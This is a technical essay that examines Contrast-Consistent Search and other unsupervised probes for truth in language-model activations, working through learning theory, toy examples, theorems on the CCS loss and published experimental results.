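Even if the split is right, labels are still needed to tell which group is which class, but very few are enough. Castelli and Cover established this in the 1990s for data from a mixture of two distributions, one for each class. According to *On semi-supervised learning* (2018), their 1995 paper shows that with infinite unlabeled data, the error approaches the lowest possible error exponentially fast as the number of labels grows.

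Their 1996 paper covers finite samples, and Sinha and Belkin restate its main result. The method has the two distributions but does not know which belongs to which class, or how common each class is. With u unlabeled and l labeled examples, the excess error is about

O(1/u) + exp(−D·l)

where D is larger the less the two distributions overlap. For two equally common bell curves whose centers are 4 standard deviations apart, D is 2, so each additional label cuts the second term by a factor of about seven. Four labels bring it below 0.001. Getting the first term that low takes on the order of a thousand unlabeled examples.

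The result depends on having the right model of the two distributions. Sinha and Belkin show that if the model is slightly wrong, the rapid improvement stops when the excess error is about as large as the mismatch. After that, more labels reduce the error much more slowly, and fitting the same model to more unlabeled data hardly helps.

Labels used only to name the two sides of a split don't have to be perfect. If each label is independently right 80% of the time, a majority vote of 11 labels chooses the wrong name in about 1% of cases. The researcher can also take these labels from easy questions, which avoids much of the difficulty of labeling hard ones. But naming the sides correctly can't fix a wrong split. If a probe has separated "Banana" from "Shed", either naming is right about sentiment only about half the time.

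Naming two groups without labels requires an assumption that distinguishes them. Göpfert and colleagues construct an extreme case with only two possible inputs, in which the more common input is always the one more likely to have label 1. Counting unlabeled examples is then enough to name both inputs. Similarly, a researcher who knew that most statements in a data set were false could name the larger group "false". This method doesn't work on balanced data, where the groups are the same size.

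CCS is usually scored by the better of the two namings. Choosing a naming takes only a few labels, but the resulting score still depends on them, so it is not the score of a method without labels. This rule also raises the baseline slightly, since a probe that guesses at random on 100 questions scores about 54% on average rather than 50%.

### Independent factors without labels

The four-cluster example has a counterpart for features that vary continuously. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues study data generated by several independent hidden factors, such as the size and color of an object in a picture. They prove that unlabeled data cannot identify these factors without further assumptions about them or how they produce the data. For any set of two or more independent factors with a joint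 density, infinitely many other sets have the same distribution and produce the same data, but each new factor depends on every original one.

The proof constructs such a set. It first rescales each factor to follow a standard bell curve, which is possible for any continuous distribution. The joint density of independent standard bell curves depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the space leaves it unchanged. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns two rescaled factors z₁ and z₂ into (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are still independent and follow standard bell curves, though each mixes both original factors. The proof then undoes the rescaling, so that the new factors have the original distributions. A generator that reverses these steps and then applies the old generator produces exactly the same data from the new factors as the old generator did from the old ones.

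The theorem does not rule out identifying the factors under extra assumptions, and several papers give assumptions that make this possible. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) shows that the factors become identifiable, up to simple transformations, if the researcher also observes another variable, such as time or a class label, that changes the factors' distributions enough.

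An older result is closer to linear probes. In *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994), Comon shows that if the data are a linear mixture of independent factors and at most one of them follows a bell curve, the data's distribution determines the factors up to order, sign and scale. The rotation argument fails here because only factors that follow bell curves stay independent when rotated in this way. Sentiment and the added word are independent two-valued features, so they would meet this condition if each simply shifted the activations along its own direction. The researcher could then recover both directions without labels, but without knowing their order and sign, could not tell which direction was sentiment or which end of it was positive.

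## Which split does a confidence objective choose when the data contain several?

Training returns only one probe, even when the unlabeled data contain several valid splits. Different splits usually give a confidence objective different values, so the choice among them is seldom random. In the small example below, the split whose groups lie further apart has the lower loss, whether or not it follows the target variable.

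### Two features and a probe of fixed length

Suppose each activation has two coordinates. The first is 3 or −3, depending on an irrelevant feature, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on the target variable. The feature and the target are balanced and independent, so a quarter of the points lie at each of (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The probe's weight vector has length 1 and its constant b is 0. Setting b to 0 prevents collapse because the points are symmetric around the origin.

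If the probe points along the irrelevant axis, every weighted sum is 3 or −3, the outputs are 0.95 and 0.05, and the mean entropy is about 0.19 nats. If it points along the target axis, the sums are 1 and −1, the outputs are 0.73 and 0.27, and the mean entropy is about 0.58 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, which the log loss below also uses. A fair coin flip has 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

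The target axis has the highest mean entropy of any direction. Turning the probe 10° away from it lowers the mean entropy to 0.57 nats, and turning the probe 45° away lowers the entropy to 0.35 nats. Unless the probe starts exactly on the target axis, gradient descent will turn it toward the irrelevant axis.

### The same features in contrast pairs

Contrast pairs don't change this result if both features flip between the two halves of a pair. That could happen if a character in the prompt endorses one of the two answers at random, since one text then contains the endorsed answer and the other doesn't. In the simplest case, the halves are mirror images, with x⁺ at φ and x⁻ at −φ. The two outputs then add up to 1 for every probe direction, so the consistency loss is zero on both axes. The confidence loss is 0.047² ≈ 0.002 on the irrelevant axis and 0.27² ≈ 0.072 on the target axis. Minimizing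 the total loss therefore selects the irrelevant feature again, since its loss is about 30 times smaller.

Real pairs are not exact mirror images. For such pairs, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, give the rule of thumb that CCS with a fixed-length probe favors directions along which the two halves of each pair lie far apart and the pairs' midpoints vary little. A midpoint far from zero pushes both outputs toward the same end of the sigmoid, where they hardly differ.

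To test this, Fry and colleagues trained probes on a weighted balance of the two spreads. With a suitable weight, the probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with CCS directions. Separate CCS runs had an average similarity of 0.78 with one another, so the approximation is fairly good. In the mirror-image example, every midpoint is zero, so only the distance between the halves matters, and it is 6 on the irrelevant axis and 2 on the target axis.

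### Adding labels for the target

Suppose the researcher has correct labels for the target, spread evenly over the four kinds of point. Training minimizes the mean log loss on the labeled points plus λ times the mean entropy on the unlabeled ones. On the irrelevant axis, the correct label gets a probability of 0.95 for half the labeled points and 0.05 for the other half, so the mean log loss is 1.55. On the target axis, the correct label gets a probability of 0.73 for every labeled point, so the mean log loss is 0.31.

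| Direction of the probe | Mean log loss | Mean entropy | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant axis | 1.55 | 0.19 | 1.74 | 2.50 |
| Target axis | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 3.22 |

The totals are equal when λ is about 3.2. Above that, the irrelevant axis has the lower total even though it classifies only half the labeled points correctly.

This compares only the two axes. If the probe can point in any direction, the switch happens earlier, at a λ of about 2.3. The best direction then jumps from the target axis to a direction about 55° from the irrelevant axis. Although this direction lies between the two axes, the probe sorts every point by the irrelevant feature, because that feature contributes 1.72 to the weighted sum and the target only 0.82.

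A λ of 3 puts less weight on entropy than it may seem to, because here it multiplies a mean. Grandvalet and Bengio's criterion sums the terms for individual points instead, so with 100 unlabeled points per labeled one, a λ of 3.2 here has the same effect as 0.032 in their formula.

A handful of real labels might favor the target axis less strongly than the labels in this example do, because only points on which the two features disagree count against the irrelevant axis. If every labeled point lay at (3, 1) or (−3, −1), the log loss would be 0.05 on the irrelevant axis and 0.31 on the target axis, so the labels would favor the wrong feature too. With four labels chosen at random, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the features agree on all of them.

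*Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt* (Li and Zhou, 2011) describes the same difficulty in semi-supervised support vector machines, which look for a boundary that is far from both labeled and unlabeled points. A few labels usually fit several such boundaries, and the one with the best objective value may not be the right one. Li and Zhou tested a standard method of this kind on 23 data sets with two types of classifier. It was significantly less accurate than training on the labels alone in 12 cases with 10 labels and in 17 cases with 100. The count was presumably higher with 100 labels because a classifier trained on that many is harder to improve on.

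### Removing the limit on length

Without labels, the preference for the irrelevant axis depended on the probe having length 1. If the weights on the target axis are ten times larger, the sums become 10 and −10, the mean entropy falls to 0.0005 nats, and the CCS loss for mirror-image pairs falls to about two billionths. Larger weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero on either axis, and in every direction between them except one that puts two of the four clusters exactly on the boundary. Without that limit on length, the lowest possible loss is therefore the same for both features, and the choice between them depends on the details of training.

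Regularization is one such detail. To produce sums of 3 and −3, a probe needs length 1 on the irrelevant axis and length 3 on the target axis. Weight decay penalizes squared length, so the penalty for the same confidence is nine times as large on the target axis. With any nonzero weight decay, the irrelevant axis therefore has the lower total loss.

The split also depends on the probe's starting direction. Any direction within about 72° of the irrelevant axis sorts the points by the irrelevant feature, so a random start does so about 80% of the time. Whether training then turns the probe depends on the probe's length. At length 1, as shown above, a probe near the target axis turns away from it. At length 2, the target axis is a local minimum, where the mean entropy is 0.37 nats and turning the probe 10° raises it to 0.39. A probe that starts close enough to the target axis will stay there,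 even though the entropy at the irrelevant axis is much lower, at 0.02 nats. A probe that starts out sorting by the irrelevant feature can also keep doing so. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) shows that, without further assumptions, entropy minimization can increase a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature it already uses.

Stopping time matters because the direction settles much more slowly than the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove this for labeled data that a flat boundary can separate. Under ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss, the weights grow forever and their direction approaches the maximum-margin boundary. After t steps, the loss is proportional to 1/t, but the error in the direction is typically proportional to 1/log t. Halving that error requires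 squaring the number of steps, such as going from a thousand to a million. So a probe can have almost no loss while its direction still depends heavily on where it started.

Soudry and colleagues add that other optimizers, such as Adam, lead to different directions. Their theorem does not cover training without labels, where the classifier's guesses can change as it trains. But it suggests that a confidence objective with no limit on length doesn't fully determine what a probe will find.

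With labels, loosening the limit favors the target axis. At length 5, the irrelevant axis beats the target axis only if λ exceeds about 190, instead of 3.2. With no limit, the target axis can bring both the log loss and the entropy to zero, while the log loss on the irrelevant axis can't fall below 0.69. The target axis then wins for every λ, provided the labels are correct and include points where the features disagree.

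Burns and colleagues trained each CCS probe ten times from different random starts and kept the run with the lowest unlabeled loss. Choosing the lowest loss protects against runs that got stuck, but in the two-feature example it would also discard the runs that found the target if the probes had similar lengths and at least one run found the irrelevant feature.

### High variance and a clear gap

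In the example so far, the irrelevant feature has both the higher variance and the wider gap between its groups. But one feature can have the higher variance while another has the wider gap, and the probe's length then determines whether minimizing entropy favors the higher variance or the wider gap.

For a weighted sum z close to zero, the entropy in nats is approximately 0.69 − z²/8. If all the sums are small, the mean entropy depends only on the mean of z², which is the variance when the sums average to zero. Minimizing entropy with a short weight vector therefore favors directions along which the activations have high variance. When the weight vector is long, only the points nearest the boundary still have much entropy, so the objective favors a boundary that lies in a gap between points.

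The table compares the mean entropy, in nats, for two directions. The activations form a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 along one direction, so it has no groups, and two tight groups at 1 and −1 along the other.

| Data along the direction | Length 1 | Length 4 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve, standard deviation 3 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Two tight groups at 1 and −1 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.0005 |

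At length 1, the probe is more confident when it cuts the bell curve through its densest part than when it separates two real groups. At length 4 the reverse is true, and at length 10 separating the groups gives much higher confidence.

Pavlidis and colleagues look for boundaries that pass through sparse regions of the data. Their method has a similar setting, the amount of smoothing in the density estimate. They prove that the best boundary approaches the maximum-margin one as the smoothing narrows. Very wide smoothing would make their criterion favor high-variance directions, much as a short probe does for a confidence objective.

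Burns and colleagues tested a probe based on the direction of greatest variance and another based on a direction whose projections look two-peaked. Across their data sets, the two had nearly the same average accuracy, at 70.1% and 70.2%. These averages exclude the language model T0, which had already been trained on most of the data sets. For T0, the accuracies were 65.3% and 79.0%.

Schouten and Bloem found that the variance method failed more badly when they took activations from the period that ends each text instead of from the answer word. On three data sets where the direction of greatest variance had been 94% to 100% accurate at the answer word, it was only 51% to 56% accurate at the period. The activations at the period still contained the information, because on each data set the second or fourth direction in order of variance was 92% to 97% accurate. CCS, which also takes consistency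 into account, averaged at least 91% accuracy on all three.

### Rescaling the activations

If a feature wins only because its axis has a larger scale, rescaling the axes should remove its advantage. We can test this in the example by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both coordinates. The centers of the irrelevant feature's two groups are then 6 standard deviations apart. The centers of the target's groups are only 2 standard deviations apart, which is just too close for the density to dip between them.

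Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation reduces the variance from 10 to 1 on the irrelevant axis and from 2 to 1 on the target axis. The irrelevant groups are then centered at 0.95 and −0.95, with a spread of 0.32 within each group, and the target groups at 0.71 and −0.71, with a spread of 0.71. At length 1, the mean entropies are almost equal, at 0.586 nats for the irrelevant axis and 0.596 for the target axis. At length 5, they are 0.09 and 0.22. The irrelevant feature still gives the more confident split because rescaling changes the distance between the groups and the spread within them by the same factor, which leaves their ratio, the feature's salience, unchanged.

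Rescaling helps when the irrelevant feature has a large scale but poor separation. Suppose its groups lie at 3 and −3 with a within-group spread of 3, while the target's groups lie at 1 and −1 with a spread of 0.3. Before rescaling, a probe of length 1 has a mean entropy of 0.26 nats on the irrelevant axis and 0.58 on the target axis. After rescaling, the figures are 0.596 and 0.586, so the objective selects the target axis by a small margin. A longer probe would widen that margin.

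Salience therefore determines which split the objective chooses when the axes have equal variance. When their variances differ, scale also matters, especially for a short probe. CCS, as Burns and colleagues describe it, subtracts means but doesn't necessarily equalize the variance in every direction, so it can choose a feature because of its salience or its scale.

Scale also influences probes trained with labels. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite the usual penalty on squared weights in coordinates where every direction has variance 1. In those coordinates, the penalty on each weight is divided by the direction's original variance, so a probe is penalized less for relying on high-variance directions. Whitening equalizes the variances and removes correlations between coordinates, so the penalty applies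 equally to all directions. Training then favors only wide margins in the whitened data.

They simulated a spurious feature on five times the scale of the target, which agreed with the label for 90% of the training points and for 50% of the test points. An ordinary probe relied heavily on the spurious feature and used random noise coordinates to fit the exceptions. After whitening, test accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than training points. (With more, whitening can greatly inflate directions that hardly vary, a real risk with activations of thousands of dimensions.)

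That result required the labels. The two features in the simulation have the same distribution apart from scale, and in each the groups are 20 standard deviations apart. After whitening, nothing would lead a confidence objective without labels to favor one feature over the other.

### What the confidence term contributes in a real model

When Schouten and Bloem removed one CCS loss term at a time on Llama-2-7b, accuracy fell far more without the confidence term than without the consistency term. The table shows their results for each data set, along with those for the full loss. Each figure is a mean over 30 random starts, using activations from layer 16.

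| Data set | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDB movie reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The confidence term accounts for nearly all of the performance on the first four data sets. On IMDB, removing the consistency term lowers average performance by 6 points and makes the results less stable, with a standard deviation of 9 points across starts.

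The directions of the IMDB probes help explain this. Probes trained on confidence alone leaned toward the direction of greatest variance, while probes trained on consistency alone had almost no component along any of the leading directions of variance.

Favoring high-variance directions steers the probe away from those where the activations barely vary, since consistency means little there. Schouten and Bloem give a second reason why this often improves accuracy. Researchers try to build contrast pairs whose two texts differ in little except the target variable, so the target is often among the largest sources of variance, particularly at the answer word.

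The same effect can favor another feature that flips between the two texts, so they propose measuring consistency relative to the spread of the activations and develop an eigenvalue method to do this. This removes the reward for variance itself, but it would not determine which feature is chosen in the mirror-image example, because both features are perfectly consistent relative to any spread.

The ablation also covers only data sets on which CCS already worked well. It is good evidence that confidence matters more than consistency when truth is easy to find, but it can't show how often truth is the most prominent feature.

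A more confident probe can be less accurate. Fry and colleagues trained CCS probes on two parts of the language model UnifiedQA: the encoder, which reads the text, and the decoder, which produces the answer. On a set of yes-no questions, the encoder probe was much more confident, but its accuracy was 52%, compared with 98% for the decoder probe.

### How often is the target the most salient feature?

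Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from images. In *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024) take the fixed representations of pretrained image models and search for the labeling of a data set that gives linear classifiers the widest margin. They specify the number of classes and add a term that rewards balanced classes, to prevent collapse.

Across 26 data sets, the method was about as accurate on average as CLIP, a model that matches images to text, with the class names supplied to CLIP. In one comparison, the method reached 99.7% on flower types and 95.5% on satellite images, but only 32.6% on car models, where methods given the class names scored between 57% and 62%. A plausible reason is that color and viewpoint separate photographs of cars more widely than car model does. The successes are impressive, but people assembled most of these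 data sets to show particular classes, so those classes are more likely to be what separates the images most.

At the other extreme, a target that isn't salient to the model may be impossible to find. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a language model had to choose the better of two poems, and the answer counted as correct was always the poem that mentioned the sun. The method searches for labels that the model can predict from one another, without training a probe. It did no better than random guessing. The model could presumably detect the word "sun" easily, but the word has nothing to do with how good a poem is.

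Canavan and colleagues tested cases in between, using school mathematics problems that each had one correct and one incorrect solution. They added an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions at random. When the feature was a statement in the prompt that a character agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense.

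Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features to the model. The order of the three effects fits the two-feature example, but they inferred salience from the damage instead of measuring it separately. A stronger test would measure how widely each feature separates the activations, use that to predict which features will displace truth, and only then train the probes.

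The same researchers also used political statements labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning, so neither feature was artificial. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. When the prompt asked about correctness, nearly every method's answers still did. The only exceptions were methods that combined many high-variance directions instead of relying on one.

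## Does requiring consistent answers exclude the wrong features?

A confidence objective favors a prominent feature whether or not it is the target variable. CCS also requires consistent answers. Burns and colleagues argue that this requirement singles out truth, because truth satisfies logical rules that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. The consistency loss expresses one such rule, and they interpret the confidence loss as expressing another, that every statement is either true or false.

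Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems which show that a great many other features obey both rules.

### Any yes-no feature can have the lowest loss

Take any function h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question contains a number and 0 if it doesn't. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Substituting these outputs into the CCS loss gives:

- consistency loss: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
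- confidence loss: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's answer is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which both equal h, so it answers "Yes" to exactly those questions that contain a number. (A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but it can come as close as we like.)

The proof is short because the loss only compares the two outputs for each question. It doesn't link answers to different questions, so all 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers to 600 questions are perfectly consistent.

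The other theorem covers probes that are less than fully confident. For any probe p and any classifier g, there is a probe with the same loss as p that gives g's answers. On questions where p and g agree, this probe keeps p's two outputs, and where they differ, it subtracts each output from 1. Comparing the answers of p and g is an exclusive or, written ⊕, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Farquhar and colleagues extend it to probabilities as a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a, which equals a when b is 0 and 1 − a when b is 1.

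In the table, p answers three questions correctly, and g answers "Yes" if the question contains a number.

| Question | p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Answer of p | Answer of g | New outputs | Symmetric loss, before and after | Original loss, before | Original loss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes | No | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0.3, 0.8 | No | Yes | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
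| Is Paris in Spain? | 0.1, 0.9 | No | No | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two columns show why Farquhar and colleagues had to change the loss to prove this. Flipping both outputs only changes the sign of p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1, so the consistency loss stays the same. But the original confidence loss is low only when an output is near 0, and flipping turns an output near 0 into one near 1. The symmetric version squares the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), so flipping doesn't change it.

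Even so, the change removes an unjustified asymmetry from the original loss. If a probe outputs the same number k for every text, the original loss is lowest at k = 0.4, where it is 0.20, and rises to 0.40 at k = 0.6. Nothing about truth justifies preferring 0.4 to 0.6. The symmetric loss is 0.20 at both.

### Which of these probes are linear?

Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems show only that such probes exist. A table listing an arbitrary answer for each question would count as such a probe. A linear probe may be unable to express most of these, and training may not find the ones it can express.

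A linear probe answers "Yes" when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻), which happens when θ·(φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)) is positive. Anything that adds the same amount to both activations cancels, so contrast pairs exclude many features. For example, a movie review's length is the same in both texts. If length only shifts both activations by the same amount, no CCS probe can sort the reviews by length.

Some of Farquhar and colleagues' CCS probes perfectly separated "Banana" from "Shed", even though, by the same reasoning, the added word should have canceled because both texts of a pair end in it. This separation is possible only if the difference between the "positive" text and the "negative" text depends on the added word. The activations must therefore contain an exclusive or of the answer and the added word, in a form that a linear probe can use.

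Truth has this form too, because whether a text is true depends on whether its answer matches the review. A language model has an obvious use for that combination but not for the one with "Banana". CCS could find the "Banana" combination anyway, which suggests that cancellation excludes fewer features than one might expect.

Wrong features that flip between the two texts also occur without anyone planting them. Schouten and Bloem searched for the direction that best satisfies the consistency rule, the one along which the two texts in each pair have the most strongly opposed weighted sums. On COPA, a set of questions about the likely cause or effect of an event, this direction sorted the answers by sentiment instead of correctness. One of the two options often describes something worse than the other, so sentiment flips with the answer just as truth does. The next direction matched the correct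 answers 70% of the time, slightly more than the best of 30 CCS runs (68%).

### Counting the labelings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe can also fit labelings that follow no feature if there are few enough pairs. For most data sets, Burns and colleagues trained on 60% of 1,000 examples, or 600 contrast pairs with 1,200 activations in total. In the language model GPT-J, each activation has 4,096 dimensions.

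Normalization makes the 600 "Yes" activations add up to zero, and likewise the 600 "No" activations. Suppose these are the only linear relations among the activations. Finding weights that give each activation a chosen weighted sum then means solving 1,198 independent linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. A solution exists whenever the chosen sums add up to zero within each group.

For any labeling with 200 questions marked "yes" and 400 marked "no", a linear probe can give the "Yes" text a sum of 10 for each question marked "yes" and −5 for each question marked "no", and give each "No" text the opposite sum. The sums in each group add up to zero, as required. Every pair is perfectly consistent, and its confidence loss is below 0.0001. The same method works for any labeling that contains both answers. It fails only when all the labels are the same, because 600 positive numbers can't add up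 to zero. A linear probe can therefore fit all but two of the 2⁶⁰⁰ labelings with almost no loss.

This limits what a low training loss can show, but it doesn't mean that CCS usually finds arbitrary labelings. Most arbitrary labelings require long weight vectors, which weight decay penalizes. Burns and colleagues also usually trained on about nine wordings of each question at once, which gives about 5,400 pairs, or 10,800 activations. That is more than twice the number of dimensions, so for points in general position, a flat boundary can produce only a tiny fraction of all labelings. But more data doesn't exclude a feature like "Banana", because a linear probe can follow it however many pairs there are.

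A probe that had only memorized random labels would also fail on new questions, but CCS probes often do well on them. Some memorization still takes place. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Roger measured the CCS loss on questions not used in training. It was sometimes higher than 0.20, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. The probes often rated both texts of a pair as true, or both as false. Their answers were still mostly right because the correct output tended to be the more confident of the two. It is hard to explain how such inconsistent probes could be accurate if CCS identifies truth through consistency.

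One of the developers of CCS replied that accuracy matters much more than loss, and that a researcher can always include the questions of interest in the training data because training needs no labels. That is true, but the counting argument then applies to those questions. If there are few enough, a low loss is not evidence that the answers are right.

### How much of the accuracy comes from consistency?

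If the consistency requirement were the main reason for CCS's accuracy, CCS should be far more accurate than methods without it. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's observation that a probe based on the top principal component of the pair differences is about 97–98% as accurate as CCS. Burns and colleagues' published averages are 70.1% for that probe and 71.2% for CCS, a ratio of 98.5%. This ratio slightly overstates how close the simpler probe comes to CCS, because random guessing, at 50%, would already be 70% as accurate as CCS. Counting only accuracy above 50%, the simpler probe's gain is about 95% of CCS's.

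Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers of CCS and the principal-component probe question by question. Two probes that are each 80% accurate, with independent errors, would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. In every case they tested, the two methods agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. They conclude that the consistency condition has little effect. But this is weak evidence, because any two methods that tend to get the same questions wrong would also agree more often than independent ones, and these two use the same activations.

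The simpler probe doesn't really ignore consistency, either. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the weighted sums for the two texts of a pair. Schouten and Bloem, who credit the point to Belrose and colleagues, note that the variance this probe maximizes can be written as

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2 Cov(s⁺, s⁻)

The first two terms are large when the sums are far from zero, which the confidence loss rewards. The last term increases the total when s⁺ and s⁻ tend to have opposite signs, which the consistency loss rewards. Taking differences between paired texts therefore imposes much of the consistency requirement. The similar accuracies are good evidence that CCS's particular loss adds little on average, but weaker evidence that consistency is useless.

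The explicit loss does help on some data. For the language model T0, CCS averaged 77.6% accuracy and the principal-component probe 65.3%. In Schouten and Bloem's tests, CCS also did well on the three data sets where the principal-component probe fell almost to chance at the final period. But removing the consistency term in their tests reduced CCS's accuracy far less than removing the confidence term.

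Burns and colleagues also found that CCS sometimes does well after training on a single contrast pair, though the results varied widely between data sets. With one pair, any probe that gives confident, opposite outputs for the two texts has almost no loss, so the loss can't have excluded many features. CCS is presumably accurate in those cases because the difference between the activations for one true text and one false text already points roughly along the truth direction.

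### Random probes and orthogonal probes

Roger tested how easy it is to find an accurate direction by measuring the accuracy of untrained probes with random weights. They averaged 75% on some of the easier data sets. With 400 test questions, choosing the better of the two ways to assign "true" and "false" to a probe's outputs accounts for only about 2 of the 25 percentage points above chance.

A simple model shows how a random direction can do so well. Suppose the target variable shifts the pair differences along one direction, and the rest of their variation is spread thinly over many others. If the target accounts for half of the total variance, a random probe averages 75% accuracy. The success of random probes suggests that the target is very salient on those data sets, and it means that accuracy well above 50% there is not evidence for the CCS loss. The developer replied that CCS still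 improves on random probes by a lot, since going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors by a factor of five.

Roger also trained CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Over 20 rounds, average accuracy fell only slightly. Burns had suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so a few more bits of information would be enough to identify the right one. Choosing among 20 directions takes between four and five bits. Roger argues that at least 20 bits are needed, because each direction can be included or left out, and the resulting combinations often work well too.

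That argument assumes that the directions represent different features. In a comment on Roger's post, Alex Mennen describes how a single feature could produce the same result. If truth adds 1 to each of 20 coordinates and falsehood subtracts 1, with a little independent noise in each, then every coordinate is an accurate probe at right angles to the other 19, but all 20 give nearly the same answers. To find out whether there are really 20 features, one would have to look for questions on which the probes give different answers.

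In another experiment, Roger removed one direction from the activations, the difference between the averages for true and false text. Neither CCS nor a probe trained with labels then did better than chance. This seemed to suggest that there was only a single feature, but a second commenter simulated data with two separate coordinates that both predicted the label, and removing the difference in means made linear classification fail there too. Once the two averages are equal, a linear probe usually has little left to use, however many features there were originally.

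### A feature shared across tasks

The best reply to the theorems is that, in practice, CCS probes work on data sets they were not trained on, so CCS is not finding a different accidental pattern in each one. Burns and colleagues trained probes on one data set and tested them on others, including tasks with different answer words. Probes trained to judge sentiment in Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other data sets, slightly more than the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same data set. Roger confirmed that a single probe trained on many data sets is nearly as accurate as separate probes for each, at least on data sets that a probe trained with labels can classify well.

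Roger also found that CCS reaches roughly the same direction from different random starts on such data, even though a vast number of labelings would give almost no loss. He rightly considers a cosine similarity of 0.4 high, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03.

These transfer results show that CCS finds something general, because neither an arbitrary labeling nor a quirk of one data set would transfer between tasks. The theorems are compatible with this, since they don't determine which low-loss probe training will find. But transfer doesn't show that the shared feature is truth. People supplied or checked the correct answers in all of these data sets, so a feature that tracked the answer most people would give could transfer just as well.

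## What have unsupervised probes found in language models?

A CCS probe that works across tasks must track some general feature, but on ordinary benchmarks several features could match the correct answers. The first experiments, in 2022, measured the probes' accuracy. Later researchers built datasets in which truth and another feature give different answers, and checked which one the probes tracked.

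### Accuracy without labels

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten data sets, covering tasks from sentiment and topic classification to common sense. They compared it with zero-shot answering, which gives the model no solved examples and takes the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Models often favor one answer regardless of the question, so they used a calibrated version that shifts the threshold until half the answers are "Yes". They also trained an ordinary probe on the correct labels to estimate how much better a linear method could do.

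| Language model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The table leaves out T0, whose training data included nine of the ten data sets. CCS's average lead of 4 points comes mostly from T5. On the other four models, the lead averages just under 2 points. CCS was also less sensitive to question wording. Its standard deviation across wordings averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers.

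These were impressive results for a method that uses neither labels nor the model's answers. But CCS was still 12.5 points below the probe trained with labels, so the activations contained a good deal of accessible information that CCS didn't recover. The gap was widest on RoBERTa and GPT-J. GPT-J is the only autoregressive model in the table, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it, as most current chatbots do. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang also describe CCS's performance on autoregressive models as poor, and they improved it by following earlier work by Belrose and Mallen. However, CCS did very well on several data sets with Llama-2-7b, which is also autoregressive.

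### Misleading prompts

The main purpose of CCS is to find what a model represents as true even when its output is false. To test this, Burns and colleagues began each prompt with several questions answered incorrectly. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts, so a model might answer the next question incorrectly too, even if it internally represented the right answer.

Most of the models were robust to these prompts. The exception was UnifiedQA, whose calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8% when the probes used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder. With activations from the decoder, which is closer to the output, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as zero-shot accuracy.

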